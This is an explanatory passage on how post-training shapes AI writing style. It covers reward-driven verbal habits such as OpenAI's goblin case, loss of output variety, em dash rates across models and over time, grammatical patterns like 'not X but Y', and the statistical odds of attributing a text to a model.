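Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the usual model of raters' choices, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. For a preference of 52.4 to 47.6, this is ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6), or about 0.096. Suppose a model can write an abstract in a plain version or in one rich in marker words, and initially writes the rich version 10% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the rich version by e^(0.096/β), with these results:

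| Penalty β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of rich versions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 93% |

Raters who are almost indifferent can therefore produce a model that writes the rich version nearly every time, if the penalty is weak enough. The figures are idealised, since they assume that training reaches the exact solution and that the rewards match the raters' choices perfectly. Even then, a preference this slight would be enough only under some settings. To multiply the odds by 29, which is how much more often Instruct used "underscore", β would have to be about 0.03.

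The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that developers can easily pass on from preference data to the final model.

The clearest documented case comes from OpenAI, which could inspect its own rewards. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage its playful tone also favoured mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the others.

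The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. Developers reuse text from one model to train the next, so many such mentions also ended up in the example answers for a later model, GPT-5.5, where OpenAI found them. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. The case confirms that a reward can create a verbal habit nobody intended and that later training can spread it. It does not show that ordinary raters caused the overuse of "delve", because this reward served one unusual personality.

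### The same openings, continued by two kinds of model

Single words are only a small part of style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared whole passages in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took 500 openings from human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces, and had base models and their post-trained versions continue them. The models came from several families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers used only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that length would not affect the comparison.

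The neural detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively. Models wrote everything after the opening in both cases, so these detectors mainly respond to the style that post-training adds, not to machine authorship. This probably stems partly from how developers train detectors, since the AI text they need to catch comes mostly from chatbots.

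Anand and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on a detector. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a huge collection of mostly human text from before 2023. The average length of these runs is the text's overlap density:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of words and ℓ₁ is the length of the run that starts at the first word. Take a four-word text whose first three words occur together in the collection, as do its last three, but not all four. The runs have lengths 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the overlap density is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations had the highest overlap density, the base models' came next and the post-trained models' had the lowest. Base models therefore do not match human writing exactly either, but post-training moves their text further away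 from it.

The base models got the opening as plain text to continue, while the post-trained models were told to write on the subject and begin with the same words. This difference in prompts probably explains some of the gap in detection rates, since an instruction encourages an assistant's style. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain text, post-training still raised the detection rate by 30.8, 50.7 and 89.9 percentage points. For the main comparison, they had also screened the base models' continuations for broken or repetitive text, so gibberish alone does not explain the low detection rates. Anand and colleagues trace part of the style to a direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, but they could not attribute the style to one step of post-training.

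### Familiar text and the loss of variety

Raters might also favour familiar writing in general, not only particular words. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is easy to process. To look for this in preference data, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and measured each answer's probability under two base models. With both models, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful.

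They call this tendency typicality bias and add it to the reward as α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model. If several answers are otherwise equally good, the solution then becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Because γ is greater than 1 whenever raters have this bias, training makes likely answers even more likely. If a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, a γ of 5 changes this to 88% and 12%. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most in tasks with many good answers, such as writing a story.

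Typicality bias explains repetitive ideas more easily than it explains marker words, because "underscore" and "delve" are not typical words. But a word that is rare overall may be a likely choice in some contexts. Few verbs fit between "These findings" and "the importance of", and "underscore" is one of them. If post-training makes likely words even likelier there, "underscore" could become much more common without raters ever favouring the word itself.

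Models lose variety after post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) showed this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions of the model, Think and Instruct, went through the same three steps with different data. Think learned to reason from the answers of two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. The table shows how much each step changed the variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

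| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss occurred when the models learned from example answers, before any training on preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found a similar pattern in short stories by measuring how predictable each story was to a base model from a different family. Training Zephyr models on example answers made their stories 24.9% less surprising per word or word piece, and the figure was almost unchanged, at 24.0%, after training on preferences. For OLMo-2 models, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. These results weaken the case for blaming preferences alone, since example answers can also give a model its style, particularly when another chatbot wrote them.

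Training on example answers can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers, depending on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary more than the human answers they should resemble, and that such training can bring variety closer to the human level whether it starts too high or too low.

Post-training can also make a model's ideas less varied while making its wording more varied. When Karouzos and colleagues had Think write stories, its score for variety in meaning was 0.20, down from 0.54 for the base model, but its score for variety in words and phrases was 0.80, up from 0.23. A model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

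In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found an extreme example of this sameness. They gave four models simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of eleven. More than half contained "lighthouse", and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name that appeared roughly 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

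One of the four models was a version of OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data for the source of the words. The words were rare in the text from the first stage of training. Even in the post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, but the words were still far rarer than in the stories the model wrote. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair in the preference data, so it is impossible to tell from their figures whether the words made an answer more likely to be preferred.

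Another explanation they suggest is that many of the other stories in the post-training data feature copyrighted characters or sexual content, which developers train models to avoid. A quiet story about a lighthouse keeper may be one of the few acceptable kinds left. If so, a model could learn to write about Elias even if no rater liked the name.

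## The em dash: how often models use it, why, and how that changed

Post-training affects punctuation as well as words. The best-known example is the em dash (—), a long dash that can replace a comma, a colon or a pair of brackets. By 2025 many readers treated it as proof that a chatbot had written a text. *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, tells the story of Bryan Vance, an Oregon journalist who writes a weekly newsletter about grocery prices. A Reddit user accused him of using ChatGPT because his newsletter contained dashes that a normal keyboard supposedly cannot produce. Vance had written it himself and likes to put a dash between a product and its price.

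### Twelve models and eight essays

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. For comparison, Freeburg counted the dashes in eight published essays by people (57,232 words in total), including literary criticism, journalism and technical writing. The table shows the rates for the human essays and seven of the models.

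| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 |
| Human essays (average) | 3.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |

Human use varies widely, from 0.33 dashes per 1,000 words in one essay to 17.12 in another. The highest human rate is 60% above GPT-4.1's. Some famous novelists also used dashes more often than GPT-4.1, though by a smaller margin. *Jane Eyre* has one dash every 90 words, or about 11 per 1,000, according to 99% Invisible.

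Eight essays are too few to establish a normal human rate, and larger collections suggest a lower one. Brewster (2026) analysed 1,276 essays from popular Substack newsletters and found about one em dash per 1,000 words before ChatGPT. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found 0.58 per 1,000 words on webpages in early 2023. GPT-4.1 used em dashes about three times as often as Freeburg's essayists but 18 times as often as ordinary webpages, so how much it overuses them depends heavily on the kind of writing it is compared with.

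Freeburg then gave four of the models the same task with extra instructions. One version banned headings, bullet points, bold type and lists but did not mention dashes. Another added "Do not use em dashes." The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
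| No formatting, no dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 used more dashes than the average human essayist even when Freeburg told it not to use any. Its rate was higher in 5,000-word essays, at 6.97 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 used none at either length tested.

These rates are rough. GPT-5.4 used 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second, although the plain request was the same. With about 10,000 words from each model, that is roughly 14 dashes versus 7.

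### Markdown, old books or raters' taste

Freeburg attributes the habit to markdown, a notation for formatting text with ordinary symbols, such as a hyphen before each item in a list. GitHub and Stack Overflow, two sites that programmers use, are full of markdown, and so is the text models learn from. In markdown, dashes of various kinds separate list items or sections. Freeburg argues that models learn to separate ideas this way, and that the em dash is the only one of these separators that is also normal punctuation. When a user asks for plain prose, the model has to drop headings and bullet points but can keep em dashes. This would explain why GPT-4.1 dropped all its formatting in the experiment but kept most of its em dashes.

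However, the request for plain prose did not mention dashes, so a model that used them for any other reason would have kept them too. Freeburg replies that other marks of educated writing, such as semicolons, do not persist in the same way, but the experiment did not test this, since it counted only em dashes and formatting. Claude's dashes almost vanished along with its formatting, which suggests that the two are connected in that model. This is also a problem for the theory, because it suggests that dashes do not generally remain after an instruction against formatting. Across the twelve models, those that formatted more tended to use more dashes, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, used twice as much formatting as Claude Opus 4.6 and no dashes.

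If the habit comes from the first stage of training, a base model should already have it. Freeburg also had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write on ten topics. It produced four dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, while the post-trained version produced none in 9,241. Freeburg takes the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency that post-training can strengthen or remove. But four occurrences are compatible with any true rate between about 0.1 and 1.3 per 1,000 words, and 0.49 is close to the rate on ordinary webpages, as one would expect if the model had simply learned how often people use dashes. Llama is also a poor choice for this test because its post-training removed dashes. A better test would compare GPT-4.1 with its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

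Freeburg acknowledges that the theory can accommodate almost any result, because post-training could have strengthened the tendency in models that use many dashes and suppressed it in models that use few. A model trained on text with very little markdown would properly test the theory, but no suitable one is available.

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, attributes the dashes to old books in the training data. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its release in November 2022, used few dashes, and GPT-4o used about ten times as many in 2024. Between those dates, AI companies ran short of high-quality text and began to scan printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. The pirated books used earlier were probably mostly recent and popular, whereas the scanned ones would have included more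 from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Dashes in English peaked around 1860, at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades. The theory explains why dash use rose when it did, and why it rose in several companies' models at once.

The quantities fit the theory less well. Goedecke puts the excess in old books at about 30%. Adding 30% to the average of Freeburg's human essays gives 4.2 dashes per 1,000 words, which is close to GPT-4o's rate but far below GPT-4.1's. Such a modest difference in part of the training text also could not produce a tenfold increase from one model to another. Some novels have many more dashes than the average for their time, but one might expect a model that learned their punctuation to pick up other old-fashioned habits too. Goedecke raises this objection himself, asking why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*, and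 calls the theory largely speculation.

Models may use em dashes often because raters like them. Dashes can make a sentence sound conversational, and Freeburg notes that they also have some prestige as a mark of educated prose. Post-training can turn even a slight preference into a strong habit, as with marker words. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who explained ChatGPT's dashes to the podcaster Theo Von. 99% Invisible reports that he described a team that decides how the model should behave and said that "users liked it. We put more in". He added that there were now too many.

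Altman's answer, a brief remark in a casual interview, does not explain how OpenAI added the dashes or why other companies' models used so many. Neither Freeburg nor Goedecke tested whether raters prefer texts with more dashes. The dashes probably did not come from raters in Africa favouring a local habit, because Goedecke found only 0.22 dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, about a tenth of the usual rate.

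Other explanations have even less support. Some people suggest that models use dashes so often because they generate one token at a time and almost anything can follow a dash, or because dashes save tokens. Goedecke objects that GPT-3.5 also generated one token at a time but did not use dashes heavily.

The evidence best supports the view that post-training determines how often models use em dashes. Altman says that OpenAI raised the rate deliberately, Llama's post-trained versions use no em dashes, and GPT-5.4 uses far fewer than GPT-4.1. Markdown and old books may have contributed, but neither explains why models trained on broadly similar text range from none to more than ten em dashes per 1,000 words.

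### The spread of dashes in published writing

Large databases often cannot show whether em dashes have become more common, because they standardise punctuation. PubMed, the source for much of the research on marker words, preserves typographic marks in only about 0.6% of abstracts. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) therefore used medRxiv, where medical researchers post papers before peer review, and whose files keep the original characters. The study checked 69,632 papers from 2020 to 2025 for at least one em dash in the Discussion section. Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

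A second study by Czuma, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (2026), examined 146,239 press releases from 480 offices of US Congress members. It counted only dashes without spaces around them, because every release opens with a place name followed by a spaced dash. The table shows the share of texts with at least one dash.

| Year | medRxiv Discussions | Congressional press releases |
|---|---|---|
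| 2021 | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 24.8% |

The share of medRxiv Discussions with an em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it. Czuma checked whether something other than chatbots was responsible. When he split the papers from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date, the share was only 0.13 percentage points higher in the later ones, so dash use had not already been rising. In the Acknowledgments, which few authors would ask a chatbot to polish, the share rose only from 0.22% to 0.46%. That small rise also makes a change in the site's software an unlikely cause, because it would have affected all sections.

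In 2025, 32.1% of papers that declared AI use had dashes in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. The rise in dashes since 2022 is also small compared with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate, based on marker words, that models had been used on 78% of Discussion sections in biomedical papers by December 2025. Most AI-assisted papers evidently contain no em dashes, either because the model didn't add any or because somebody removed them.

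The evidence from Congress is weaker. Dashes rose from 0.116 per 1,000 characters in 2024 to 0.217 in 2025, but a new Congress and administration took office in January 2025, and new staff may have had different writing habits. However, the rate nearly doubled even in the 224 offices that issued releases every year, and it rose by about the same factor for both parties. The number of hyphens hardly changed, so software was not just converting hyphens into dashes.

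Czuma had also decided to trust the measurements only if no more than 2% of releases still had a dash from the opening line after automatic cleaning. About 5% did. Most of these leftover dashes had spaces around them and so were not counted, and ignoring the first 200 characters of every release barely changed the result. Czuma still describes the study as exploratory because it failed this test.

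In both collections, em dashes increased later than marker words such as "delve", which were already surging in 2023. Czuma suggests that professionals adopted chatbots slowly and waited for better models. A simpler possibility for the medical papers is that GPT-3.5 hardly used dashes, so researchers who relied on it in 2023 picked up its vocabulary but not the punctuation. The figures from Bestvater and colleagues fit this account. On webpages published after ChatGPT's release, a set of typical AI words more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2024, while em dashes did not increase. Dashes then rose from 0.63 per 1,000 words in early 2025 to 1.12 in early 2026, by which time the words had levelled off. It is harder to explain why dashes did not increase in Congress until 2025, months after GPT-4o came out, though the change of staff may partly explain it.

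### What OpenAI announced, and what newer models do

On 14 November 2025, Altman announced a "small-but-happy win" on X. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reproduces his post, which said that if users tell ChatGPT in their custom instructions to avoid em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do". Custom instructions are preferences that a user saves in the settings and that apply to every conversation. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes a Threads post by OpenAI with the same condition. OpenAI had made the model better at following this instruction, but it had not announced that ChatGPT would use fewer em dashes by default, so text from users who left their settings alone could contain as many as before.

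The default rates have also fallen since then, at least in some models. Freeburg's figures for GPT-5.4, from early 2026, already show a large drop from GPT-4.1. In September, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, reported that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. The same project tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 9,974 topics for which it also had human articles, using a prompt that did not ask for a human style or warn against typical AI habits. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the dashes almost disappeared, but 2,548 other words, phrases and sentence patterns were still at least twice as common as in the human articles.

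Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows the same change. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis gave successive models 900 questions in English. The previous version of Fable used an average of 6.4 em dashes per answer, and the new one uses about one in every 20 answers. The new answers are also 43% shorter, but the drop per word is still almost 99%. Despite using fewer dashes, the new version had only an estimated 25% chance of beating the old one in a comparison of how natural their overall style was. Anthropic has not explained what it changed.

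The decline has been uneven. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, asked 17 models for blog posts and similar informal texts, with prompts designed to produce dashes. Keleher's *Em dash investigation code* measures dashes per character. At roughly six characters per word, his results come to about 11 dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 (close to Freeburg's figure), 7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is well above Freeburg's figure for the older GPT-5.4, but it is based on only 26 dashes, and the two tests asked for different kinds of writing.

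Models also differ in which dash they use and whether they put spaces around it. In Keleher's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes, while GPT-5 left them out around 87 of 89. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used only the shorter en dash, so a search for em dashes would have found none. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, lalitm describes a programming session that switched from Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5 partway through. Fable had used 11 em dashes in the code comments, where Opus 5 instead interrupted its sentences with 36 double hyphens. Opus 5 still used as many em dashes as ever in its chat replies.

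### Five dashes in 500 words

Suppose that somebody submits a 500-word text with five em dashes. Freeburg's rates give the number to expect from each possible writer, which is half the rate per 1,000 words. If this number is λ, and dashes occur independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly five as

e^(−λ) × λ⁵ ÷ 120

where 120 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The table shows the result for two models and two human writers.

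| Writer | Expected number of dashes (λ) | Chance of exactly five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.31 | 17.39% |
| Heaviest human user | 8.56 | 7.34% |
| Average human | 1.62 | 1.82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.076% |

GPT-4.1 is about 9.5 times as likely as the average human to use five dashes (17.39 ÷ 1.82). If the suspect uses dashes as often as the heaviest user in Freeburg's sample, that ratio drops to about 2.4. If the suspect could only have used GPT-5.4, the comparison reverses, and the average human is about 24 times as likely as the model to use five dashes. The result therefore depends on which model a writer might have used and how often that writer normally uses dashes, and a teacher or editor seldom knows either.

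The average human has a 20% chance (e^(−1.62)) of using no em dashes in 500 words, while GPT-5.4 has a 49% chance. The absence of dashes in a text of that length is therefore evidence for GPT-5.4 over the average human, by about 2.5 to 1, so deleting every dash to avoid suspicion can make a text slightly more like the output of a recent model.

All of these odds are too large, because dashes do not occur independently. A writer who sets off a phrase in the middle of a sentence needs two of them, and a list like Vance's may have one in every line. Some people also use many dashes, while others use none. At the average rate for 2025, a congressional press release of median length (2,377 characters) would contain about 0.5 dashes. If dashes were scattered at random, about 40% of the releases would have at least one, but only 24.8% did, because the dashes were concentrated in fewer texts.

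Mosteller and Wallace dealt with the same problem in the *Federalist* papers by using a distribution that allows more variation between texts. The geometric distribution is a simple choice of this kind. With the same average rates, it reduces the odds for GPT-4.1 over the average human from 9.5:1 to about 2:1, and the odds for the average human over GPT-5.4 from 24:1 to about 5:1. GPT-4.1 and the heaviest human user become almost impossible to tell apart, at 1.1:1. The geometric distribution may exaggerate how much dashes cluster in ordinary essays, and Freeburg's sample of eight is too small to settle that. A fair estimate for one suspect would need several texts that person wrote before chatbots existed.

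## Sentence patterns and rhetorical habits

Someone who wants to hide a chatbot's help can delete the dashes and replace "delve" in a minute, but changing the grammar takes longer because it means rewriting the sentences. Programs can count grammatical patterns with a parser, which labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence. Those labels are enough to find most constructions, and a text search finds stock phrases. The table gives invented examples of patterns that researchers have counted.

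| Pattern | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The mayor left the hall, *ignoring the reporters*. |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | The *renovation* of the bridge caused *disappointment*. |
| Passive without an agent | The window *was broken*. |
| Adverbial clause | *Although it was raining*, they walked home. |
| Clauses joined by "and" | The bus was late *and* I missed the film. |
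| Downtoner | The soup was *barely* warm. |
| Intensifier | The soup was *absolutely* perfect. |
| Correction ("not X but Y") | This *isn't* a bakery. *It's* a love letter to bread. |
| "Less X, more Y" | The office feels *less* like a bank and *more* like a library. |
| Parallel structure | She knew the town, she knew the river, she knew the road. |
| Uneven sentence length | She waited. When the last bus finally came round the corner, its windows white with frost, nobody got on. |

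### Grammar in matched texts

A fair way to compare a model's grammar with people's is to have the model continue a text that a person has already continued. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E) this way. They collected 12,000 human-written texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and film scripts. They split roughly the first 1,000 words of each in half, gave the first half to six models and asked each for 500 more words. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. All six produced usable text for 8,290 of the originals.

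The researchers then counted 66 features per 1,000 words in the human and machine continuations. The features come from the linguist Douglas Biber, who used them to compare kinds of text, such as conversations and legal contracts. The post-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to two times as often. GPT-4o used passives without an agent about half as often as people did. The Llama base models stayed much closer to the human rates, and the larger Llama's grammar was no more human than the smaller one's.

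This matches what Anand and colleagues found with detectors, and the design has a similar flaw. The base models received only the text, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to match the style, tone and diction of the opening. That instruction should have brought the post-trained models' grammar closer to the human version, so it is unlikely to have caused the gap.

The shortage of passives also fits the work of the linguist Karolina Rudnicka, who told the Reuters Institute that ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly avoid the passive voice when they review drafts. Both also remove "in order to", which is correct but wordy.

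Language models change a text's grammar even when they only edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays written by people alone with essays written with a model. Those written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, largely because impersonal arguments replaced arguments from personal experience. When the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, adjectives still rose by 40% to 87% and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

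Human and AI writing differ less in scientific papers. Miletić and Falk associate models with more negations and adverbial clauses, and people with more conjunctions, compound nouns and dates. Models also seldom produce references and often delete them when revising. However, a regression that combined such features reached an AUROC of only 0.65. One likely reason is that scientific prose was already dense and full of nouns, so a model that tends to produce this style changes it less.

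The same overlap makes student writing difficult to judge. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,619 data analysis reports from an introductory statistics course between 2021 and 2025 with HAP-E's academic texts, which now include continuations by GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The students' style moved towards that of the models, most in the first and last fifths of the reports, roughly the introduction and conclusion. It also moved towards the style of published articles by statisticians. A student who has simply learned to write like a professional could therefore look more like a chatbot on these measures.

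### Repeated sequences and even sentences

Two sentences can have the same structure without sharing many words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across a collection of texts, which they call syntactic templates. "Offers a warm and funny portrait" and "becomes a dark and lonely place" both follow the template verb, article, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun. This template appeared 103 times when the model OLMo-7B summarised the reviews of 500 films.

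On average, about 95% of the models' film summaries contained at least one template of six labels, compared with 38% of the human texts. The 38% averages the figures for individual reviews (29.3%) and the summaries that people wrote of them (46.4%). The human summaries are the better comparison because the models had the same task.

Longer texts also have more chances to contain a template. The next table shows the share of texts with at least one template and, in brackets, the number of templates per word or punctuation mark.

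| Writer | Film summaries | News summaries | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% (0.040) | 36.0% (0.013) | 83.3% (0.049) |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% (0.041) | 91.2% (0.025) | 74.0% (0.030) |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% (0.041) | 91.0% (0.026) | 95.7% (0.011) |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% (0.151) | 83.2% (0.024) | 99.5% (0.030) |

After adjusting for length, GPT-4o's film summaries are hardly more repetitive than people's, although Llama's still are. The news summaries are better evidence that models repeat themselves more, since all three models used about twice as many templates per word as people did. In medical reviews, which follow a strict formula, people used more templates per word than these models. Shaib and colleagues don't claim that templates can detect AI text, and the medical results are a good reason to be cautious about using them that way.

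The templates appear to come from the first stage of training. Shaib and colleagues found that 75% of the templates OLMo produced were among the most common sequences in a sample of its training text, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model had already learned the templates by the time the first copy was saved during training. This is consistent with the evidence from HAP-E, because a base model has to know every common sentence structure, and post-training can change how often the model uses each one. Shaib and colleagues measured template rates only in models that had had some post-training, so their figures don't measure how much post-training added to those rates.

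Models also repeat whole phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in a large collection of model-written text and 870 times in the human-written one. People used a wider range of words and phrases.

Sentence length is easier to measure. Suppose two paragraphs each have four sentences, with an average of ten words per sentence. If every sentence in the first has ten words, its standard deviation, which measures the spread around the average, is 0. If the sentences in the second have 3, 22, 5 and 10 words, its standard deviation is 7.4. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that sentence lengths varied more in news by people than in news by models. Evenness is risky evidence against an individual, though. According to the newsletter AI Sidequest, people who did not grow up speaking English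 may also vary their sentence structures less and have fewer words they feel comfortable using.

### "Not X but Y"

Chatbots often use constructions like "not X but Y" to deny something nobody had suggested, which makes an ordinary statement sound like a discovery. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, gave the Reuters Institute a typical example: "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution." Dead Language Society's *Why ChatGPT writes like that* lists the construction and heavy use of parallel structures as part of a voice that ChatGPT and other models have converged on. The construction is normal when it corrects a real mistake, as in "The meeting is not on Monday but on Tuesday."

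The Washington Post looked for such habits in 328,744 ChatGPT messages. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the analysis found that "not just X, but Y" was becoming more common, as were contractions such as "it's" and "you're". About 70% of the messages contained an emoji, and about a third contained a tick. These figures describe ChatGPT's replies to users and don't apply to documents that people submit as their own, because few people would leave the ticks in an essay or a job application, and a request for formal prose would remove most of the contractions.

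The construction has outlasted better-known habits. Druck reports that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than people do, but describes what things are not 12 times as often. Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as people, and Gemini uses intensifiers 13 times as often. As with em dashes, these multiples depend partly on the human writing used for comparison. *How to spot AI writing* (The Economist, 2026) compared the magazine's own articles with versions by four chatbots, and also checked the results against journalism from CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post to avoid mistaking the magazine's quirks for those of people in general.

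Even when a model uses a pattern much more often than people do, a short text gives only modest odds. If people use a correction of this kind once in 5,000 words and a model uses it 12 times as often, 500 words will contain an average of 0.1 corrections when written by a person and 1.2 when written by the model. Assuming the corrections occur independently, finding exactly one favours the model by 12 × e^(−1.1), or about 4 to 1, and finding none favours the person by e^(1.1), or about 3 to 1.

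People can also produce the pattern on purpose. Rodriguez Louro (2026) opens *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* with a series of such denials that ends in "an undeniable revolution", then reveals that she wrote them herself to imitate a chatbot.

### Which habits belong to one family of models

If all models had the same habits, a detector could learn them from one model and recognise the others. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested whether habits are shared across 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The models continued the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English. The researchers measured style on six dimensions that Biber had derived from dozens of features by grouping those that tend to occur together. For example, a text with many past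 tenses and third-person pronouns scores high on the narrative dimension.

Most models moved the texts in the same directions on three of the dimensions:

- They became more informational and less involved. "I think you'd love it here" is involved, while "Visitor satisfaction has increased since the renovation" is informational.
- They referred to things more explicitly. "Put it over there" depends on the situation, while "Place the box which arrived yesterday in the kitchen" is explicit.
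- They became less abstract. Passives are among the main features of Biber's abstract style, so this agrees with their scarcity in GPT-4o's text.

The models shifted most consistently towards explicit reference. They imitated narrative well, which suggests that a story's past tenses and pronouns are poor evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it.

Human texts also change between their first and second halves, so Milička and colleagues used that change as a yardstick. A model's score on each dimension is

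average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two human halves

A score of 50, where the colours in the chart of results reach full strength, is a smaller difference than it sounds. Scores are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, the standard error is one twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 20 is a shift of one standard deviation. Many human texts differ that much between their first and second halves. A high score is therefore firm evidence about a model's average style but much weaker evidence about who wrote a single text.

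The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall, with shifts about as small as those between two halves of a human text. No model came this close in Czech, where the best score was about as bad as the worst in English. A detector that relies on grammar might therefore recognise AI text more easily in smaller languages, if it had enough human writing in the language for comparison.

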